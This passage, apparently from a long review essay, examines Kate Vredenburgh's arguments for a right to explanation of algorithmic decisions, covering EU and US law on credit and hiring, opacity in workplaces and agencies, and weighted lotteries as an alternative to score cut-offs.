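Human experts are probably the most expensive part of the proposal. Vredenburgh suggests that AI systems could answer people's questions where individual decisions have lower stakes, leaving human advisers for appeals and similar procedures. Munch and Bjerring (2025) discuss this possibility in *Can large language models help solve the cost problem*. A language model could make an explanation easier to understand, but it would still need an accurate description of the institution's rules.

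### When the right rules out opaque systems

Vredenburgh accepts that some processes will allow only very abstract and somewhat inaccurate explanations. She proposes a test rather than a ban on all of them, because complex but accurate models can help distribute benefits fairly.

Vredenburgh first considers the stakes and what the process distributes. If the stakes are low, the right does not apply. If they are high and the process distributes harms or entitlements, such as punishments or welfare payments, the right rules out opaque procedures that give people no opportunity to understand how to follow the rules. The case for human experts is also stronger here, as with legal aid for criminal defendants. If the stakes are high but the process distributes benefits, such as jobs, more abstract explanations are enough, provided candidates understand the criteria equally well.

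The next part of the test is how much informed self-advocacy matters in the society in question. If incomes are very unequal and poorer people need loans to get an education, correcting a mistake in a loan application matters more, so lenders owe more personalised explanations. Each model's criteria matter less if the government makes banks use several scoring models.

The line between entitlements and benefits is hard to draw. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement because she says one credit decision has higher stakes than one employer's decision about an application. That is reasonable if employers judge independently. But if they all buy the same personality test, as may have happened to Behm, one score can shut a person out of a whole part of the labour market. The second part of her test can account for this, since uniform criteria make self-advocacy more important, but then nobody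 can classify a decision by looking at one employer alone.

She also limits the right in two other ways. Where other protections such as appeals are weak, explanations may achieve too little to justify their cost. And sometimes a society should reduce the need for explanations. If only a few routes lead to a good career, applicants will seem to need detailed personal advice on getting onto one, but opening more routes may be the better remedy.

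### Can explanations make decisions worse?

Cordasco and Véliz identify a drawback of explanation that free experts cannot remove. They argue that an explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (others can check it independently). These requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where people must discover the criteria instead of setting them in advance. The conflict arises for human decision-makers, and they find a structurally similar one in AI systems.

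Choosing the director of a new laboratory might be such a decision. The panel may learn what it wants only by comparing candidates, when an unusual applicant shows what the job could be. If the panel must give each unsuccessful candidate an account that outsiders can check, it has an incentive to count publications and years of management experience, and may appoint a worse director. For this reason, Cordasco and Véliz deny that self-advocacy alone can ground a general right to explanation.

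Vredenburgh's test allows for this case, because the job is a benefit and she asks only for the rule and the main reasons for it. But if the panel has no rule until it has finished, it cannot tell candidates in advance even roughly what to aim for. The objection has less force against punishment or welfare eligibility, where legislators set most of the criteria. The difficult cases are open-ended decisions that impose harms, such as whether to remove a child from home. Vredenburgh would rule out an opaque procedure there if parents could not learn how to comply. Cordasco and Véliz could still require an explanation on grounds of legality or fairness. Their argument therefore weakens the basis and generality of her right more than it weakens the duties she defends in the most serious cases.

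Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, questions whether accurate opaque systems lead to better decisions, since people usually decide what to do with a system's output. In one study that Buijsman cites, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters with an 85 percent accurate system did worse and put in less effort than those with a 75 percent accurate one. In another study, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5 percent of the time alone and 53.9 percent with help from an 86 percent accurate system, because they mostly kept their own answers when the system's were different.

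These results are a good reason not to equate a model's accuracy with the quality of decisions. They don't refute Cordasco and Véliz, because the researchers knew the right answers in advance, and the dispute is about decisions for which nobody has yet settled what counts as a right answer. Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. Buijsman reports that common explanation techniques brought little or no improvement, although explanations designed for a particular task helped in a few studies.

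Buijsman suggests keeping opaque systems away from the decisions that need explaining. One health insurer lets an AI system approve claims that score highly, and sends the rest to employees who assess them without its help. Anyone whose claim fails can then get reasons from a person. This is a cheap way to meet Vredenburgh's demands, but it depends on approvals harming nobody, which isn't the case when a hundred people compete for one job and choosing one means refusing the rest.

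### Credit scores and European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and about the significance and likely consequences of those decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Where an exception permits such a decision, people can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

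The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, in the preamble. Scholars debated for years whether the regulation created a right to explanation, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* argued in 2017 that the regulation contained no legally binding right of this kind. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have changed the legal position.

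The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, only the lender would owe her the information, and the lender did not have it. Josef K. faces the same division-of-labour problem with his arresting officers.

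In February 2025 the Court ruled on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a contract costing ten euros a month. It held that the controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The controller cannot meet this duty by just supplying a complex formula, but it may be able to do so by telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the controller claims a trade secret, it must submit the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that customers need not receive enough information to recalculate their scores.

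Vredenburgh's paper predates both rulings. Like her proposal, the Court's standard requires intelligible principles instead of code and treats explanation as a means of contesting decisions. It falls short of her proposal because the controller need not defend those principles, so a customer might learn that her age lowered her score without learning why age should count. Article 22 also leaves out most decisions in which officials exercise real judgement, and neither article provides a free expert. But the law goes further than she does in covering a decision about a ten-euro phone contract, which might not meet her threshold for high stakes.

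*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that technical explanations alone do not satisfy the right to contest a decision under Article 22(3). It also misreads Vredenburgh, citing her for the idea that a right to explanation covers any evidence that helps people understand a decision. She argues that mere evidence is not enough.

### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of the decisions that Article 22 leaves out, because it can apply even if a person makes the final decision. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation to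 explain the system's role and the "main elements of the decision taken".

It is uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of its provisions, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the amendments, lists eleven changes, none to Article 86. But according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, do not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. On a literal reading, Article 86 is already in force, but a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then.

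Article 86 is closer to Vredenburgh's view than Article 22 is, because the duty to explain applies even when a human is involved in the decision. But it covers only decisions that involve an AI system, so an opaque bureaucracy with paper files would have no duty to explain under it, and the "main elements" that must be explained need not include a justification of the rule. The GDPR may also change, since proposed amendments were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

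### Refusals of credit and jobs in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision, and the lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. But according to the official commentary on the rules, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. Vredenburgh would want the lender to state the rule about residence and explain why it is sensible. However, the law gives applicants something more personal than her general explanations, because the reasons must concern their own application.

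Vredenburgh contrasts the right to explanation with discrimination law. US employers do not generally have to explain each rejection, but they may have to justify a hiring practice if statistics suggest that it is discriminatory. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has used a rule of thumb that treats a hiring rate below 80 percent of another group's as a warning sign. If an employer hires 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, the second rate is 60 percent of the first, which is below that threshold.

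Vredenburgh thinks her test explains why the law treats credit and jobs differently. She also thinks that requiring employers to justify a practice once there is evidence of disparities can expose unfairness better than requiring every employer to state its motives in advance. But this approach depends on someone collecting the figures and acting on them, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on such disparities. Private lawsuits remain possible, but an employer defending its practice in court gives its justification to a judge, and most of the people it rejected may never hear it.

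## Opacity in workplaces and public agencies

Vredenburgh begins *Freedom at Work* with a thought experiment in which an oracle who is never wrong promises that an unjust society will become just within five years. Five years later the society is just, and a central algorithmic system allocates benefits and burdens and administers the laws. The system is too complex for anyone except an oracle to understand. The citizens can be certain that their society is just, but they don't know why. Vredenburgh expects many readers to feel that something is still wrong.

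In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh values explanations because they help people influence rules, plan by them and correct mistakes. The oracle's society is supposed to be perfectly just without explanations, so if it is still objectionable, explanations must matter for some further reason. But such a society is hard to imagine, because her earlier argument implies that a society is unfair if its members can't follow or contest its rules. Readers who accept that argument may dislike the oracle's society only because they don't really believe it is just. The example therefore proves little by itself, and her case depends heavily on her account of what the society lacks.

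### Being at home in one's institutions

People can't help endorsing, opposing or being indifferent to the institutions they live under. Vredenburgh calls this stance a practical orientation. It guides conduct: an indifferent person may conform, while someone who rejects an institution may protest or opt out. It can also be mistaken. A teacher has reason to endorse a school system that promotes equality of opportunity, and to oppose one whose function is to preserve an unjust class structure.

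The idea comes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who held that people have social freedom when they are at home in their society. This requires institutions that secure the conditions of freedom for everyone, which is the objective part. People must also be able to see that the institutions deserve their support and to identify with their roles in them, which is the subjective part. People are alienated when either part is missing. Vredenburgh is interested in subjective alienation, in which something systematically prevents people from understanding what their institutions are like, whether good or bad. This can happen even in a just society.

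She also thinks that people in bad institutions have an important kind of freedom if they understand their situation. If someone is only pretending to be your friend, it is better to find out and adjust your attitude than to remain happily deceived.

Vredenburgh gives two reasons why the citizens couldn't just endorse their society on the oracle's word. First, a practical orientation is supposed to express a person's own deliberation, so it should rest on reasons that the person can state. Second, the orientation has to guide people in new situations. No job description covers every case a teacher faces, but a teacher who understands why children should spend years in school can fill in the gaps sensibly.

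The second reason again makes explanation sound like a means to something else, here doing a job well. The first reason supports Vredenburgh's conclusion better, since it would apply even if the oracle also told the teacher exactly what to do. Vredenburgh holds that understanding what makes an institution good or bad consists in grasping a correct normative explanation of it, so the explanation is part of the orientation, not a tool for reaching it. She adds that the explanation's value still comes from the value of relating to one's society in the right way, so she does not claim that explanations would matter to someone who lived under no institutions.

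### How work becomes opaque

Vredenburgh identifies three sources of opacity at work: technical complexity, isolation and loss of control. She thinks complexity is the least serious, though it gets most of the attention. Workers rarely need to know how a model turned inputs into outputs to judge whether it should be used. Similarly, if nobody's freedom before trial should depend on access to money, a defendant can see what is wrong with a bail-setting algorithm without knowing how it arrived at a particular sum. People sometimes do need to know the rules, as with Indiana's automated welfare system, but functional transparency is enough in those cases.

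Isolation is harder to overcome. In *Ghost Work* (2019), Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri describe Ayesha, a gig worker in Hyderabad who checks photographs for Uber through an online platform. Uber's software compares a driver's selfie with the photo on record. If it finds a discrepancy, perhaps because the driver has shaved off his beard, the platform pays someone like Ayesha to decide whether both pictures show the same person. This work is divided into tiny tasks, and workers may not know what the larger task is. People who label images may not know that they are building a database, let alone what it is for or whether it overrepresents some social groups.

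The platforms also tend to give workers no way to talk to one another, and they obscure the rules for payment and suspension, which spares them costly disputes. Workers partly overcome this. Vredenburgh notes that they share tips on messaging apps and online forums and steer friends towards trustworthy platforms, sometimes at a cost to their own earnings. This suggests that the isolation results largely from how companies design the platforms, and that companies could reduce it without explaining their algorithms.

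One of the two forms of loss of control occurs when a measure displaces the purpose it was supposed to serve. Standardised tests, for example, can lead teachers to "teach to the test" and feel that the school system has taken on a life of its own. AI makes this more likely because it needs a target that a computer can process, optimises for one or a few goals, and can apply them across a whole economy. An employer who wants loyal staff might train a hiring model to predict who will stay for five years. The model would not account for anything else that makes a good employee, and the people it selected could gradually change how everyone in the company understood the job.

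In the other form, managers control workers through nudges, which steer people without giving them orders. In Vredenburgh's example, Uber withheld the destination and fare until a driver had accepted a ride, sent misleading messages about high demand, and awarded meaningless badges. A driver who gets an unexplained order from a manager at least knows whom to ask about it, but a nudge leaves the driver with no such person to ask. A manipulative nudge also discourages the driver from asking whether the task is worth doing.

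Vredenburgh uses terms from the philosopher G. A. Cohen to describe how these conditions can alienate workers. Some work like automata, without understanding what they are doing. Others are divided against themselves, because their job requires them to act against their own values.

### A duty or an ideal?

Vredenburgh calls it a "plausible moral target" that everyone should have access to conditions that tend to enable understanding, including the availability of normative explanations. She thinks it would be too strong to require employers to make their workers understand, because this could be intolerably expensive and would intrude on people who would rather devote their attention to something else. She concludes that there are "normatively weighty reasons" to make normative explanations available. This conclusion is weaker than the right she defends in *The Right to Explanation*, and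 she does not apply the test of necessity and tolerable cost that she uses there.

Some specific duties might pass that test. A platform could easily tell Ayesha what her answers are for, or show a driver the fare before the driver accepts. A general duty on employers to provide normative explanations is harder to defend. Where work is unjust, workers need what Vredenburgh calls an undermining explanation, which reveals what is wrong with the institution, and employers are the least likely to supply it. Unions, researchers and other workers are better placed to do so. The argument therefore supports a duty not to obstruct such explanations more clearly than a duty on employers to explain why the workplace is good or bad. Letting workers contact each other is one way to meet the duty not to obstruct.

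Vredenburgh also considers whether focusing on opacity is a distraction, since AI is making many jobs worse in more obvious ways. Service workers may learn their schedules from software the night before a shift, whether or not they can find childcare, and employers record keystrokes and movements in warehouses. She agrees that no amount of transparency could make it rational to identify with a job that has an objectionable purpose. But understanding can help people see that others are in the same position, which gives them a basis for collective action. This is a good reply, although it defends explanation as a means to collective action rather than as an end in itself.

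### The indifferent official

Opacity in a public agency affects both officials and the people who depend on their judgement. In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) argues that AI in government is often more like a street-level bureaucrat, such as a caseworker, teacher or police officer who applies policy to individuals, than a neutral source of information or something like a policymaker with its own values, which is how many moral discussions treat it. Comparing AI to a street-level bureaucrat raises the question of what moral dispositions it has.

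The comparison is attractive when a rule is vague. Suppose a law gives benefits to people who take "reasonable steps" to find work. The legislature has chosen the policy, but someone still has to decide whether a man who missed two interviews while his daughter was ill has taken reasonable steps. If software makes that decision, its role falls between supplying information and making policy.

In *When the State Meets the Street*, Zacka (2017) describes doing such work for eight months as a receptionist at an antipoverty agency in the north-eastern United States. On his first morning, the agency had just stopped seeing people without appointments, and a man with two screaming children shouted at him. Zacka wanted to drop everything and help, then wanted to put the man in his place. Finally, he stared at him blankly and said that he was just doing his job. That afternoon, a case manager told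 Zacka to send her anyone without an appointment who he thought needed to see her. This meant he had some discretion, and he found that he could hide it by repeating that he was just doing his job.

Zacka derives three types of official from the three impulses: the caregiver, the enforcer and the indifferent. According to Sager, a philosopher who reviewed the book, indifferent officials withdraw behind supposedly inflexible rules and overlook relevant differences between clients. Caregivers may neglect everyone else for the sake of a few, and enforcers may be so determined to prevent abuse that they become insensitive to need.

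Vredenburgh thinks that the AI systems public agencies use often behave like the indifferent type, and that relying on them can leave an agency with too little variety in its moral dispositions. Zacka also emphasizes the importance of this variety. As Schmitz and Bryson (2025) explain in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, officials with different dispositions correct and complement one another, and some question instructions or blow the whistle. One indifferent caseworker might refuse the man who missed his interviews, but a colleague could notice and object. If the same system handles every case, there may be no such colleague, and he will get the same answer at every office.

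Uniformity also protects people from an enforcer who dislikes them, and consistent mistakes are easier to detect in the figures than scattered ones. So the worry is most serious where the rules are vague and people's circumstances differ in ways the system does not record. Anastasopoulos draws a similar distinction in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* (2025), asking which decisions agencies may standardise and which must stay with humans because fairness or rights are at stake.

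Schmitz and Bryson share the concern about variety but doubt the comparison with an official. They object that there is no set of identical machine bureaucrats to count, and that even calling a system "indifferent" may be too optimistic, since it may favour the interests of the company that provides it. They prefer to see AI as part of the institution's structure, like its procedures and records. It can extend what officials can do, but it cannot bear responsibility, because accountability depends on penalties, and its operators can delete or reprogram any aversion to them. If people treat the system as a moral agent, the result is an "ethics sink", in which responsibility disappears.

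The two views are largely compatible, since Vredenburgh's comparison is about how a system treats people, while Schmitz and Bryson are concerned with who must answer for it. They think officials can verify a system's work without understanding its mechanism, for example by reading two documents to see whether it has correctly highlighted the points in dispute. This is convincing for tasks with checkable answers, but less so in the case of the man with the sick daughter, because an official could check that decision only by making it again.

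Vredenburgh considers how much freedom human officials should have in *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice* (2022), her review of Chiara Cordelli's book *The Privatized State*. Cordelli argues that widespread privatisation is illegitimate because private actors impose their will unilaterally on others, whereas bureaucratic decisions can be legitimate in the right institutions and with the right ethos. Vredenburgh replies that bureaucracies face a similar problem. Agencies that make policy need more democracy if people are to rule themselves, but more democracy conflicts with the reasons for having a bureaucracy. She also denies that officials and private contractors differ starkly in "free purposiveness", roughly the freedom to set and pursue their own ends. She would give officials more of this freedom than Cordelli does, and contractors less.

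This fits her concern about indifferent machines, but it makes the right to explanation harder to satisfy, because claimants can then learn less from the rules about what to expect.

### Two applicants and a cut-off

When a decision depends on a score with a cut-off, everyone above the line gets the good and everyone below it does not, with no room for judgement. Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, argues that this is sometimes unfair and that a lottery would be fairer, although the cut-off seems fair because it is consistent.

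Vredenburgh relies on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to how strong those claims are. A claim is a reason to give something to a particular person because it is owed to them, and it can rest on need, agreement or desert. If you run out of drinking water after a disaster and your neighbour has some to spare, you have a claim on your neighbour, but running out of onions gives you no such claim. As she uses the terms, other reasons can outweigh a claim but not a right. People can also have claims on a group. For example, creditworthy people have a claim that some bank should lend to them, though not that any particular bank should.

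Vredenburgh defends the kind of weighted lottery that Broome proposes for goods that can't be divided. A person with twice as strong a claim gets twice the chance, just as people can share a divisible good in proportion to their claims.

Suppose a lender has money for one more van loan and uses a credit score cut-off of 620. Three people apply, with scores of 621, 619 and 540. A credit score does not itself measure the strength of a claim, so assume also that the first two applicants have equally strong claims and the third has a claim half as strong. Their chances of getting the loan under four procedures are as follows.

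| Procedure | Score 621 | Score 619 | Score 540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 620 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Lottery among the strongest claims | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Equal lottery | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Weighted lottery | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The usual complaint about cut-offs is that the applicant with 619 is rejected despite being just as creditworthy as the one with 621. A coin toss between the two would answer that complaint. Vredenburgh's complaint is that the applicants with 619 and 540 each have some claim to the loan, but the cut-off gives them no chance of getting it. An equal lottery would give them a chance, but the two stronger applicants relied on the lender's public criteria and can object that it ignores their stronger claims. The weighted lottery is her compromise between these complaints. On her view, a cut-off is fair only if everyone above it has an equally strong claim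 and everyone below it has none.

The complaint becomes more serious when many institutions use the same model or similar ones, which researchers call an algorithmic monoculture. If five lenders all refuse anyone with a score below 620, the applicant with 540 has no chance with any of them. If each lender held a separate lottery on the terms above, with a 20 percent chance of winning, the applicant's chance of winning at least once would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The lotteries would have to be independent, because one draw shared by all five would leave the chance at 20 percent.

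### Objections to the lottery

Most philosophers who write about fairness and lotteries would use lotteries only to break ties. Brad Hooker gives the example of one dose of medicine that could save either your life or my little finger. If your life is a thousand times more important, a weighted lottery gives me roughly one chance in a thousand, and taking even that risk with your life seems absurd. Vredenburgh answers that the threat to your life may leave my claim with no weight at all, and that the intuition against a lottery is strongest in one-off cases. She asks readers to imagine being a patient with moderate kidney disease in a country where every decision-maker gives scarce kidneys to the most severely ill, so the patient knows in advance that they will lose every time.

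She also argues that the rules that rank people are partly arbitrary. A society could have chosen other, equally just institutions, or its officials could have carried out the same policy in another permissible way, and people who now have weak claims might have had strong ones. This is a good argument about hiring, where employers can reasonably disagree about what makes a good employee. It is less persuasive about allocating kidneys, because although doctors could classify severity differently, almost any sensible classification would put a dying patient first.

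A weighted lottery may also need cut-offs. If the lender puts everyone below 600 in the weaker class, someone with 599 gets half the chance of someone with 601. Vredenburgh replies that institutions' rules partly create people's claims, so claims will often fall into categories with sharp boundaries, and that even a lottery that misclassifies some people gives everyone a chance. The first reply creates a difficulty for her, because if the lender's published minimum is 620, the applicant with 540 has no claim under that rule. The complaint must then rest on need or on people's equal standing to pursue their own plans, which are much harder to turn into weights.

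One objection is that people with hardly any claim would also get a chance. If everyone who longs to play in an orchestra gets a tiny chance of a job, untrained people will outnumber trained musicians and orchestras will fail. Vredenburgh replies that nobody needs that particular job to have a fair opportunity in life, and that welfare considerations can justify leaving out very weak claims. In some other cases, she accepts that people with weak claims should get a chance, because giving them none would be unfair.

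Tim Henning objects that lotteries aren't special because any arbitrary choice would do, such as picking the person whose name begins with the letter nearest to "a". She grants that this may be true when claims are equal, but when they are unequal, arbitrary picking would produce chances of 40, 40 and 20 percent only by coincidence, so someone has to design a lottery.

Vredenburgh treats fairness as one reason among others, so she does not conclude that banks must use lotteries. She thinks fairness is probably outweighed when a group must send someone on a dangerous mission and one member is much more likely to succeed. It counts for more in allocating kindergarten places. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024) mentions the use of lotteries to allocate COVID-19 treatments and places at schools and medical schools.

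A lottery would change what an explanation has to include. An applicant refused under a fixed rule can compare her own figures with it and spot a mistake, but if she loses a draw, she can learn almost nothing from the result about whether the lender weighted her claim correctly. She would need to know her weight and the reasons for it, and someone would have to check that the draw wasn't rigged.

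### Worker autonomy

Vredenburgh again studies the workplace in the project *Your Boss is a Machine*, which began in September 2024 with funding from UKRI, the British public research funder. In its description of the project, LSE expects AI that takes over tasks or amplifies people's skills to benefit workers, but considers "economic and moral deskilling" caused by AI a serious threat to autonomy, especially for people early in their careers. The project aims to develop a new moral theory of worker autonomy, study the effects of AI on workers in the UK, and produce measures that can help evaluate regulation.

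*Freedom at Work* suggests one difficulty for such measures. A driver who enjoys collecting badges may report feeling free even when the platform has hidden the fare, and a survey only about feelings would not detect the hidden fare.
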